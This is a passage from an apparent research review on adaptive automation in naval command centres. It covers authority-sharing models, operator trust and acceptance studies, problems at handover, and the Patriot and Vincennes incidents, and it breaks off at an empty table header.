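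Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In the model, the sensor may give a false alert. The pilot may hesitate, or may misjudge the situation because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert for different ways of dividing authority, weighting the loss from each outcome by its probability.

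The analysis proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Just below V1, the computer should have it if the pilot may hesitate, unsure whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation. The pilot and the computer may be equally capable throughout, but the pilot has less time to use their judgement as the aircraft accelerates.

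A better display can save some of that time. An "engine failure" warning means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki suggested showing "Go" or "Abort" directly. But in experiments that Inagaki, Takae and Moray reported in 1999, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between person and computer did.

Some combat aircraft have a system that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot reacts strongly enough, the system does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the system leaves the pilot in control for as long as the pilot can still prevent the crash, then takes over and pulls up by itself.

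Inagaki also argues that automation could have prevented a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. After a ground warning, the crew of a Boeing 757 applied maximum thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, which an automatic mechanism could have retracted for them. This switch of control needs no advance consent because it supports an action the pilot has just taken, and it is hard to imagine why anyone would want both maximum thrust and speed brakes.

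Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki used a simulated emergency at a nuclear plant to compare automation that waited for the operator's consent, allowed a limited time for a veto, or acted and then informed the operator. The veto gave the shortest expected completion time, which suggests that removing the human completely is not always fastest. Acting first gave the best result for workload.

### A missile approaching minimum range

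The naval equivalent of V1 is the last point at which a launch can still succeed. Suppose a missile flies at 600 knots, or one nautical mile every six seconds, and the system recognises it eight miles from the ship. To meet it outside the interceptor's minimum range, the ship must launch before the missile is three miles away. The officer therefore has 30 seconds to decide. In the 2007 Dutch recordings, one warfare officer took an average of 32.9 seconds to answer ordinary signals. An officer would probably answer a missile warning much faster, but might also be dealing with three other missile warnings.

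Once an incoming missile is inside an interceptor's minimum range, it is too late for the operator to approve a launch or for the system to take over and fire that interceptor, although guns or decoys may still help. The trigger for automatic control must therefore depend on the latest useful launch time rather than the minimum range.

Inagaki describes two modes of the Aegis combat system besides manual control. In "automatic special" mode, a person must still press the fire button. The fully automatic mode is for attacks that leave the operator too little time to act.

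A simplified version of Inagaki's comparison shows what a navy would have to estimate before allowing such a mode. Let *p* be the probability that the track really is an attacking missile. If it is, the officer approves the launch in time with probability *q*. If it is harmless, the officer wrongly approves with probability *r*. *M* is the loss if a missile gets through, and *F* is the loss if the ship fires at something harmless. Assuming that a timely shot always succeeds, firing without consent has the lower expected loss when

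*p*(1 − *q*)*M* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*F*.

The left side is the expected loss when the officer does not approve engaging a missile in time. The right side is the expected loss from wrongful launches that the officer would have stopped. As time runs out, *q* falls and the case for letting the machine act strengthens.

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrongful launch is ten times as bad as a missile getting through, and that the officer would wrongly approve 20% of harmless targets. If the machine estimates a 95% chance that the target is hostile, it should fire without consent only when the officer has less than about a 58% chance of approving in time. If it estimates a 70% chance, it should wait even if the officer will never answer. Time pressure alone therefore does not justify giving the machine authority to fire.

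The comparison with take-off is imperfect. Engineers can measure how often an engine sensor gives a false alert, and crews know V1 before take-off. A navy cannot measure *p* as easily, because an enemy may use decoys or copy the behaviour of civilian aircraft. There is also no agreed way to compare the loss of a ship with the destruction of an airliner.

A practical design could change who has authority as the missile approaches. At eight miles, the system would propose a launch and wait for the officer's consent. At five, it would announce that it will fire unless the officer objects, with 12 seconds left before the last useful launch time. The officer would have to permit firing without consent in a working agreement before the attack, and the permission would cover only tracks with strong evidence of a missile, such as a very low, fast approach combined with radar emissions from a known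 missile. The officer would still decide, at any distance, whether to fire on a fast aircraft that had only failed to answer the radio, even if the decision might come too late.

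## What makes operators accept or refuse machine control

An officer may refuse to let a machine fire without human consent even when doing so would lower expected losses. Designers who want to predict such a refusal can collect evidence of stated attitude, observed use and appropriate use. Stated attitude is what people say about a machine, for example in a trust questionnaire. Observed use is how often they leave a task to the machine when they have a choice. Appropriate use means accepting the machine's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

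Questionnaires can suggest that operators accept automation when their behavior shows reluctance to use it. In an experiment by Lehman (2019), participants trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, but they still tended to keep control themselves when it was highly reliable, even though they then ran out of time on some tasks.

### Trust and confidence in one's own skill

Operators are more likely to do a task by hand when they have more confidence in their own abilities than in the automation, according to earlier research summarised in *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system. An expert may therefore refuse a machine that a beginner accepts, even if both have equal confidence in it.

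*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis from the University of Illinois, reports three experiments on how operators' trust in automation and confidence in themselves relate to their use of it. In the second experiment, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. The third experiment confirmed the pattern with different faults.

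This is strong evidence about observed use, but the percentages probably overstate the influence of the two attitudes. They also reflect individual biases, and a time series model of this kind uses earlier values to predict later ones. It could easily predict the choices of someone who always preferred manual control, whatever that person thought of the machine.

*The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* separates aids that are always present from those a person can turn on and off. An aid's accuracy and the difficulty of the task affect how much people depend on an aid that is always present. The few studies of aids that users can switch on and off suggest that neither factor affects the decision to use them, but that trust combined with self-confidence does. Accuracy could still affect that decision indirectly, by changing trust over time.

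Self-confidence may also help explain why stated trust did not predict use among the 17 US Army aviators in the experiment by Ranes and colleagues. Two aviators who trusted the automation equally could differ widely in how well they thought they could fly without it.

A heavy workload can make operators more willing to use automation. *Understanding Is Key* describes experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation during faults because they could no longer manage the plant by hand. The Army aviators were also more likely to follow a prompt to use automation when their workload was higher. Operators who accept automation under these conditions may do so only because they have no better option.

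Triggers based on forecasts offer help before the overload begins, when the officer still feels in control and has the least reason to accept it. If the system waits until the officer feels unable to cope, the officer is more likely to accept help but has less time to check the machine's work.

### Software that estimates trust

Some TNO research explored how a system could detect and correct misplaced trust. Van Maanen (2010), in *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams*, proposed building models of human trust and attention into support software. The software would run such a model during the work to detect problems such as too much or too little trust, then change its advice or its own autonomy. The user would not have to set up the support in the middle of a crisis.

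Van Maanen studied two models of trust. One treats trust in each source of help as independent, and the other treats it as relative to the other sources, which is closer to the comparison between machine and self. Another study examined why people under-rely on advice, rejecting it when they would do better to follow it. Possible causes included bias towards their own answer, the order in which they see the advice, how well they understand its reasoning, and their feeling of responsibility.

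The approach has a risk in a command centre. Suppose an officer repeatedly rejects the machine's "neutral" label for a fishing boat because a helicopter crew has seen weapons on board. The software doesn't have the crew's report, so it could treat the rejections as a sign of too little trust and make its advice more insistent, or take over the track. A model of trust can detect that an officer relies on the machine less than usual, but it can't identify this as a mistake without information about whether the machine is right.

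### Reliability as the officer experiences it

Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) studied trust and self-confidence together in *Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks*, one of several studies in which people's trust rose after automation succeeded and fell after it failed. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) argued that safety sometimes requires a machine to change its own level of automation and make decisions under time pressure, but that people might not accept this. They analysed ratings of how much people trusted the automation to be effective. Such ratings measure attitude, and people may trust a reliable machine without wanting it to take authority from them.

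Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake.

An officer can see many false alarms even from an accurate system, because most contacts are harmless. Suppose 200 contacts pass through a sector, two of them hostile, and the machine judges 95% of each kind correctly. It will warn about

198 × 0.05 ≈ 10 harmless contacts and 2 × 0.95 ≈ 2 hostile ones.

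A system can be 95% accurate, as its designer says, even when five out of six warnings the officer receives are false. The officer's acceptance is likely to depend more on this experience than on the designer's figure.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reviews evidence that people also often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect automation to be perfect and are shocked by its mistakes. But refusing an aid can be sensible. The same article cites research suggesting that an aid may make performance worse than having no aid when its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. If a navy measured acceptance only by how often officers used such an aid, it would count sensible refusals as failures.

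### Knowing how the machine tends to fail

Users may accept an imperfect machine more readily if they know what kind of mistake to expect. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested this with an automated target recognition system that produced few false alarms in one condition and many in another. Participants who knew about the system's bias trusted it more than those who did not (*p* = .040). The effect was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in trust by the study's measure. The two groups included roughly 70 people.

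Such a briefing takes little effort. An instructor could tell officers that the software often labels low-flying helicopters as suspect but seldom misses a missile. Treating the two kinds of warning differently would then help officers use the system appropriately. Higher trust alone would not help if it only made them agree with the machine more often.

Working agreements make an adaptive system somewhat more predictable, as did the weighted trigger in Miller's drone experiment. But neither shows whether predictability would persuade an officer who already objected to machine control.

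### First experience with a system

Trust also depends on when failures occur. In the first experiment in the Illinois thesis, a fault affected trust for several later trials. In laboratory studies, trust usually recovers when the machine works correctly again.

Participants in those studies have to stay until the session ends, so they see the machine improve. Headquarters staff, however, can abandon a tool after it performs badly for one morning and return to their old method. They then get no new evidence about the tool, so their low opinion of it can persist after engineers have fixed the fault. This is a good reason to test a prototype thoroughly before its first users see it.

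The 2023 NATO exercise STEADFAST JUPITER offered a more realistic setting for studying first encounters. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023) describes plans to use an AI prototype called ANTICIPE in the exercise. The software was meant to help staff develop and monitor the commander's critical information requirements, the information a commander needs most to make decisions. The planners wanted to examine how it affected decision-making and the handling of these requirements. Their stated aims did not include measuring trust or acceptance, although either could determine whether staff used the software enough for it to have any effect.

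### Responsibility for the use of force

An officer who trusts the system may still refuse to let it fire because of who would be held responsible for the launch. Another officer might welcome automation because it makes them feel less personally responsible. Van Maanen's studies included participants' feelings of responsibility, but no laboratory task carries the consequences of killing someone.

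Experimenters usually use money to represent risk. Tatasciore and colleagues told students that a wrong decision on a high-risk mission would reduce their bonus more than one on a low-risk mission. The students chose to see a fuller explanation of the machine's advice on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that was not significant. An earlier study with the same kind of bonus found that higher risk made people check the advice more. Even if the results agreed, a navy could infer very little from them about how an officer would behave before shooting at what might be an airliner, because the participants risked only a few Australian dollars.

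*Understanding Is Key* gives some evidence that operators are more likely to stop using automation when its wrong decision creates further problems for someone who is already overloaded. A false identity label that leads other ships to change course could reduce a warfare officer's acceptance of automation more than several false labels that the officer quietly corrects.

### Aircrew consent and command culture

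The US Navy recognised early that technical performance might not be enough. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) lists assessing aircrew acceptance among the six main objectives of a research programme on adaptive automation in tactical aircraft. The report's seven papers deal mainly with performance, workload, situation awareness and the control of automation, so the programme had made acceptance an aim but did not yet have results on it.

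One of the programme's draft guidelines recommends automating the harder or less rewarding tasks, because pilots prefer to do the easier or more rewarding ones themselves and will implicitly consent to losing the others. The guideline draws on experiments in which people did several tasks at once. When the researchers made a tracking task change faster, performance on a classification task improved, while tracking performance did not change significantly. The researchers suggested that people had changed their strategy in response to the rewards of each task. This is only indirect evidence about acceptance, since nobody in the experiments had to agree to machine control.

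The Dutch design gives the machine the easy tracks and leaves the hard ones to the officer. This does not necessarily conflict with the guideline, because easy work is not always rewarding. The Dutch warfare officers left distant traffic unidentified when they were busy, and would probably have been willing to hand it to the machine. An assistant trained to complete the whole picture might be less willing. Scoring can also make easy work rewarding, as the points for manual gauge resets did in Montgomery's NASA experiment.

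At a workshop described in *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level*, NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence asked participants about cultural obstacles. In groups of four or six, they called for a full change of culture and more training, and thought that trust could develop only over time. They also proposed dividing work according to how well people and machines perform, and asked what exactly humans can do better.

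Those opinions are less independent than they appear, because the organisers had just presented a paper recommending new command hierarchies, shifting authority and more training in how such systems work. Participants then discussed how to put its suggestions into practice under time pressure, which left little room for someone who opposed the whole idea. Because the workshop recorded only what people said after hearing the case for machine teammates, it cannot show whether they would have let one take over a task.

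*Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the hardest part of using AI in command is gaining the organisation's trust. It says better software will have limited effect while military institutions make decisions as they did before. This is plausible for adaptive automation, because an officer who privately accepts a switch to machine control may still avoid it if superiors would blame them for the outcome. To separate the effect of culture from that of the machine, researchers would have to give the same system to several navies, or to units with different rules about who answers for its mistakes.

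### Transparency as a route to acceptance

If officers refuse automation because they can't tell why it recommends something, a better explanation should help. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with students who supervised uncrewed vehicles. On each mission, a program recommended one of two vehicles, and the student either accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The weight of each factor varied by mission, and rain and other conditions could change how a vehicle scored on these factors.

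The program was right on 80% of missions. Its low-transparency display showed how much weight it gave each factor. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle it rated best on each factor and how it had calculated the scores. If the program had left out rain on one route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and an attentive student could spot the error.

In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions each. They had the low display for 50, the high display for another 50, and a free choice for the remaining 50. The second experiment had 88 students and presented each condition in a separate block of 50 missions, whereas the first had mixed the low and high displays.

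| Result | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Free-choice missions on which students chose the high display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Correct advice accepted, high against low display | 92% against 88% | Higher with the high display |
| Wrong advice rejected | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Ability to tell right advice from wrong | No significant difference | No significant difference overall (*p* = .07) |

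The better explanation made students more willing to accept correct advice, but not significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. In the first experiment, it also made them more inclined to agree with the program in general. Each set of 50 missions had 40 correct and 10 wrong recommendations, so raising the acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92% adds 1.6 correct decisions. That gain would disappear if students rejected wrong advice 16 percentage points less often. On a warship, accepting one wrong recommendation to fire could do more harm than accepting many correct ones does good.

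When Tatasciore and colleagues combined these results with four of the group's earlier data sets, they found a clearer benefit. Across all six, the high-transparency display helped participants tell right advice from wrong. Where the experiments allowed a comparison, decisions were also faster, workload ratings lower and trust higher. But accuracy improved because participants accepted more correct advice. They did not get better at rejecting wrong advice, and their tendency to agree increased. Transparency therefore seems to increase acceptance more dependably than it helps operators detect errors.

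Practice may matter too. In the second experiment, the display made no significant difference among students in the first block, but in the last block those with the high display were better at telling right advice from wrong than those with the low one (*p* = .03). An officer may need several sessions to learn to read an explanation, so a one-afternoon trial could miss its benefit.

Letting students choose the display did not improve their accuracy over either fixed display, so it did not lead them to use the program more appropriately. They chose the fuller explanation more often for missions they had rated as difficult. In the first experiment, they rated their workload higher when they had to choose. In the second, they trusted the program more when they had a choice than when they had only the low display, but no more than when they had only the high display.

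Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) similarly warn in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation To Individuals* that operators may want more or less control than they need. A navy could reasonably give officers a choice to improve acceptance, but it would have to test separately whether they chose well.

Other evidence on explanations is mixed. Lehman found no effect of transparency on trust, and the US Army aviators' results on transparent displays were inconsistent. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested a display of the program's confidence in its own advice. When the stated confidence was lower, people rejected more of the wrong advice but also accepted less of the correct advice, so the display brought no overall gain. People also took longer and reported more workload when the stated confidence was lower.

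### Evidence from serving crews

Few of these studies measured all three aspects of acceptance.

| Study | Stated attitude | Observed use | Appropriate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* | Trust, self-confidence | Use of automatic controllers | Not measured directly |
| Itoh and colleagues | Trust | Not the subject of the analysis | Not the subject of the analysis |
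| Lehman | Trust | Keeping or giving up control | Partly, through time-out errors |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Trust, usability | Agreement with advice, choice of display | Correct acceptance and rejection |
| NATO C2COE | Opinions in discussion | None | None |
| Ranes and colleagues | Trust | Use of optional automation | Partly, through task performance |
| Dutch naval trial | Trust | No free choice of mode | Partly, through correctness of labels |

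Much of the evidence on appropriate use comes from students. They had no careers to protect and lacked years of practice at the task, so they probably had less confidence in their skill than a warfare officer has. The Army's 17 aviators were professionals, but they worked on flying subtasks.

Of these studies, only the Dutch naval trial measured how much serving command-centre personnel trusted adaptive automation, and it had eight participants. Even if all eight had agreed, much doubt would remain. If 31% of all officers would refuse a particular form of machine control, a random group of eight would still include no one who would refuse it about 5% of the time.

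## What goes wrong when control changes hands

Officers who accept machine control still have to hand tasks over and take them back. They may lose track of who has a task or resume it without knowing the current situation, and the system may switch control back and forth too often. While the machine has the task, officers may also accept a decision they should have challenged. Adaptive automation causes more switching and more confusion about who has a task than fixed automation does, but it may make officers less likely to accept the machine's decisions uncritically.

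### Losing track of who has the task

Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about what the automation is doing. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *ACT ARC Recommendation 17-1* uses the term "unintended autoflight state" to describe automation guiding an aircraft in a way the pilots do not want.

The same thing happens on ships. IMCA's *Automatic control navigation problem* describes a vessel whose chief officer meant to stop outside the 500-metre safety zone around an offshore platform but forgot to switch off automatic control. The vessel did not respond as he expected and entered the zone at three to six knots. The master, also on the bridge, noticed the mistake, switched to manual control and stopped the vessel 10 to 60 metres from the platform, a distance it would cover in at most about 20 seconds at six knots.

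If an officer in a command centre wrongly believes that the machine is doing a task, nobody does it. This is more dangerous than wrongly believing that the task is still theirs, which wastes time because the officer and the machine both do it. Montgomery's students made this second mistake most often when the computer controlled every switch between manual and automatic control.

The Dutch division of work by track makes mode confusion more likely. A task can pass between the officer and the system because the system has changed the level of automation for a whole group of tracks, or because a single track has a new label. An officer who remembers every setting can still be wrong about who is doing a task for a particular aircraft. Under fixed automation, the division of work stays the same, so the officer only has to learn it once.

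### Rowan's three studies

A switch can also take effort even when the operator notices it. Rowan (2023) examined both problems in three studies for a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*. Each study analysed data from 40 students and staff of the school. Participants did four tasks at once: watching instruments, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, answering radio calls and managing fuel. Automation could take over only the joystick task, called tracking.

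Rowan first modelled the work in IMPRINT, US Army software that estimates how much each task demands of sight, hearing, thought, speech and movement. In the model, workload fell as soon as tracking became automatic.

The first study compared easy and hard versions of the work, and the second added automatic tracking. In the third, each participant worked for 20 minutes without a break, and the conditions changed every five minutes. Pupil diameter differed significantly just before and just after a change, whether Rowan compared periods of 5, 15 or 30 seconds. Participants' own workload ratings also differed between the 30-second periods. Rowan concluded that a switch can raise workload for up to half a minute, even when it takes work away from the operator. Performance did not change significantly, but the software recorded it only as five-second averages, which may have hidden brief lapses.

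Rowan then added the switch to the model as a separate task, with a demand of 7.60, compared with 11.30 for manual tracking and 1.67 for automatic tracking.

| Direction of the switch | Demand before | Demand during the switch | Demand afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual to automatic | 11.30 | 1.67 + 7.60 = 9.27 | 1.67 |
| Automatic to manual | 1.67 | 11.30 + 7.60 = 18.90 | 11.30 |

By these figures, automation reduces workload only about a fifth as much during the switch as it does afterwards. Taking the task back is temporarily two-thirds more demanding than ordinary manual tracking. A system that returns work as soon as an officer has a little spare capacity could therefore overload the officer again.

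The figure of 7.60 is an assumption that Rowan took from the software's standard values, not from the participants' data. The measured effect may also have more than one cause. Every run included easy and hard periods, so at least one of its three changes also altered the difficulty of the other tasks. The changes also followed a timetable, whereas an adaptive system would switch when the operator was already struggling.

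The evidence of mode confusion is more direct. Six participants in the second study were wrong about whether tracking was automatic, so the automation did not reduce their workload. Extra instructions prevented the mistake for the rest of that study. But in the third study, 15 participants failed to notice immediately that automatic tracking had begun, despite six overt cues and training that covered the change. A contact on a naval display may give no such cues, because it can look the same whether the operator or the machine is identifying it. Designers would have to mark the machine's tracks, as the German ADAM prototype does with red badges.

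### Switching back and forth

If every switch of control does some harm, a system that switches repeatedly can do more harm than good. For example, a system that calculates a workload index every 30 seconds might switch control back and forth if six readings fall close to its threshold.

| Rule | .68 | .72 | .69 | .73 | .66 | .71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help whenever the index is above .70 | Off | On | Off | On | Off | On |
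| Start above .70, stop below .60 | Off | On | On | On | On | On |

The single threshold causes five switches in two and a half minutes, although the officer's workload hardly changes. If the officer needs half a minute to adjust to each switch, there is never enough time to recover before the next one. With separate thresholds for starting and stopping the automation, control switches only once.

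As with track counts, help can lower the index that triggered it, so the gap between the starting and stopping thresholds must be wider than that drop. If help starts at a reading of .72 and lowers the index by .15, the index falls to .57, which is below the stopping threshold, and the system withdraws the help. A stopping threshold of .50 would prevent this, but the machine would then keep the work for longer after the scene had become quiet.

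Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, described a similar loop in combat aircraft, in which the effort of taking back control triggers the automation again. They feared that short periods of help would distract pilots so much that they would turn the system off. They therefore proposed a minimum time between switches of the same task. This limits the number of switches however much the index changes, but it also delays a switch that the operator urgently needs.

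The results of their experiment were less alarming than they expected. Six experienced pilots did tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks while tracking alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Tracking was most accurate with the 15-second cycle and significantly worse with the 60-second cycle. The pilots reported more effort and time pressure with the shortest cycle, but neither difference quite reached statistical significance (*p* = .08 and .06). Three of the five who completed the final questionnaire said they could not track at their best immediately after taking over.

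The tracking results do not support the conclusion in the article's abstract that excessively short cycles are disruptive, nor do they show that frequent switching improves skill. In the first 15 seconds after a return to manual control, accuracy was about the same for all three cycles. The longer cycles scored worse because tracking deteriorated later in each manual period. With the 15-second cycle, the automation took over before that could happen.

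Practice can reduce the benefit of automation as well as the harm from switching control. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) tested 24 non-pilots on a similar set of tasks. In each 30-minute session, everyone worked manually for the first and last ten minutes. During the middle ten, automation did one of the tasks for 18 participants, while a control group of six continued manually. Automating one task improved performance on the others by an average of 12.5% over four sessions, but the benefit was statistically reliable only in the first session. Manual performance improved with practice, while performance with the automation hardly changed. The participants had initially trained only in manual control, so Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people may need specific training in supervising automation.

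Performance did not drop measurably when participants took the task back. However, they had more practice by then than in the manual period before automation, and any improvement from practice could have hidden a small loss. The Dutch naval trial was too short to show whether the benefit of its adaptive mode would fade.

Neither experiment found that switching lowered scores, but the tasks were easy to resume. Someone who takes back a tracking task can see immediately how far the target is from the centre, whereas an officer who resumes work on an unknown aircraft needs to know where it came from, whether it has answered the radio and what the helicopter crew reported.

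### Returning without an up-to-date picture

People who do a task themselves keep their picture of the situation current as they work. When a machine takes over, they may stop looking for the details the task requires, and when the task returns to them, they have to rebuild that picture while doing the work. Warning them before the switch helps. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes an experiment in which a car's automation switched off without warning and 75% of the drivers could not keep the car in its lane.

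Operators who lack practice find it harder to take back manual control. In 2009, the automatic flight system of Air France flight 447 handed control to the crew shortly after it detected faulty airspeed readings. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause.

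On a warship, the most likely reason for control to return suddenly to the operator is enemy action. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, point out that battle damage may force an operator to take over at the worst possible time, when the situation is too complex for the automation and the task may be only the operator's secondary duty. They also describe a dilemma for designers, since a machine that can work alone only for short periods saves little labour, but one that almost never needs help leaves the operator out of practice. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) warns that when the level of automation changes, the remote operator of an autonomous ship may receive more sensor data than they can process.

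Onnasch and colleagues found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that as automation did more of the task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. These losses are expected to be greatest when automation moves from presenting and analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. In the Dutch design, that boundary lies between CONSENT and VETO.

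A larger experiment gives an idea of how much performance suffers. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students prevent collisions in simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the decision to them. For the other half, it changed an aircraft's altitude by itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

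The two groups caught similar shares of the missed conflicts, but students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them. An aircraft at 480 knots covers about 1.6 nautical miles in that time. When students rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found no effect of workload, so the figure is uncertain. If it holds, it supports the concern that adaptive aids appear when operators are least able to check them.

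Shayne Loft, one of the researchers in that study, also worked on experiments with simulated submarine track management, which is closer to naval command work. Participants classified contacts and monitored their movements. In three experiments that Chen, Visser, Huf and Loft published in 2017, automation collected and analysed information but left decisions to people.

| Type of automation | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
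|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Better than without automation | Lower | Worse |
| Switched by the participant | Moderately better | Lower | Worse |
| Switched by the system according to task load | No benefit | No benefit | Worse |

Adaptive automation somewhat reduced participants' situation awareness without benefiting them. This may have happened because they had to adjust to switches they had not chosen, but the experiments do not establish that this was the reason. None of the three types significantly harmed performance after participants returned to manual control.

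Tatasciore and colleagues reported another submarine experiment in 2020. Late in the task, the automation disappeared unexpectedly or, for some participants, began to give wrong advice. Students coped with losing the automation, whether it was a simple aid or one that recommended decisions, and with wrong recommendations. The lumberjack effect is therefore not inevitable. But the students had used the automation for only one session, so they could not have lost skills as an officer might over months at sea.

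In both submarine studies, automation also worsened performance on another task that participants still did by hand. In the 2017 experiments, this task used much of the same information as the automated ones. An officer in a command centre could have a similar problem after handing over identification but keeping threat assessment. To judge whether an aircraft is dangerous, the officer needs to know its height, course and behaviour, which they would have noticed while identifying it.

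Compared with automation that is always on, adaptive automation keeps the officer away from a task for shorter periods and gives more chances to practise. But the officer also has to take the task back more often, and each time must form a new picture of the situation. This may be worthwhile for quick tasks such as identifying airliners, but a long investigation of a suspicious vessel would usually be better left with whoever has followed the vessel from the start.

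### Patriot in 2003

Even when the handover goes smoothly, operators can accept a machine decision they should have questioned. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can recommend a launch or fire automatically.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and received no reply to its electronic friend-or-foe query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

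The British board of inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not the threat from Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had little outside information to check Patriot's classification against. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

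On 2 April, a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the crew received an order to make their launchers ready but no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. In this account, the second loss involved mode confusion as well as misplaced trust.

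The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If all those sorties had come within Patriot's range and it had misclassified one in 10,000 as a missile, a hypothetical rate, about four friendly aircraft would have been tracked as missiles alongside the nine real ones, making up nearly a third of the missile tracks. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, along with better identification and communications.

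John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the losses for the Army. He concluded that Patriot's developers had automated its functions without thinking enough about the job left to the crew, and that the Army had relied on routine drills when crews needed the expertise to judge the machine's decisions. In a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, he argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever authority the crew formally has.

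The Tornado case supports Hawley, since people decided to fire but had little basis for deciding otherwise. Management by consent could not protect the aircraft under those conditions. Some evidence suggests that leaving the final step to people helps them stay alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled weapon release than when everything was automatic. But faster responses would not have given the Patriot crew better information.

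Telling crews to trust the machine less is not reliable either. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when their trust was above their own average, but in the group's earlier experiment, higher trust had made participants slower. Regular practice at the task is more promising. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people who took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes were better afterwards at detecting the automation's failures. Adaptive automation can include such periods, which fixed automation lacks. To prepare a crew for what happened in Iraq, the practice would have to include friendly aircraft that the machine had classified as missiles.

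### Vincennes in 1988

Manual control can fail just as badly. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's crew shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. They had mistaken the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them.

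The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. The Navy's investigation concluded that the system had worked as designed, and that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of the data had played a significant part in the mistake. According to a later explanation, Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for another aircraft, which really was descending. If so, the display may have contributed to the mistake.

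An adaptive system could have taken over routine tracks while *Vincennes* fought the gunboats. The Dutch CONSENT level might have helped without any change of control, because the machine could have warned the crew that their assessment did not fit the aircraft's climb and civilian code. An officer in the middle of a gun battle would still have had to notice the warning and believe it. Such a warning would not have saved the Tornado, because its misidentification began with the machine.

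## Newer designs for AI agents and uncrewed vessels

The 2009 Dutch framework had one officer, one machine and a screen full of tracks. Later designs put several AI agents on one ship, let a crew direct uncrewed boats or aircraft, or have software draw up plans for people to choose from. Their designers still have to decide which tasks can pass between people and machines, what triggers a switch and who sets limits on switching.

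| Design | What can change hands | What triggers a switch | Who sets the limits | How a veto works | What people have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
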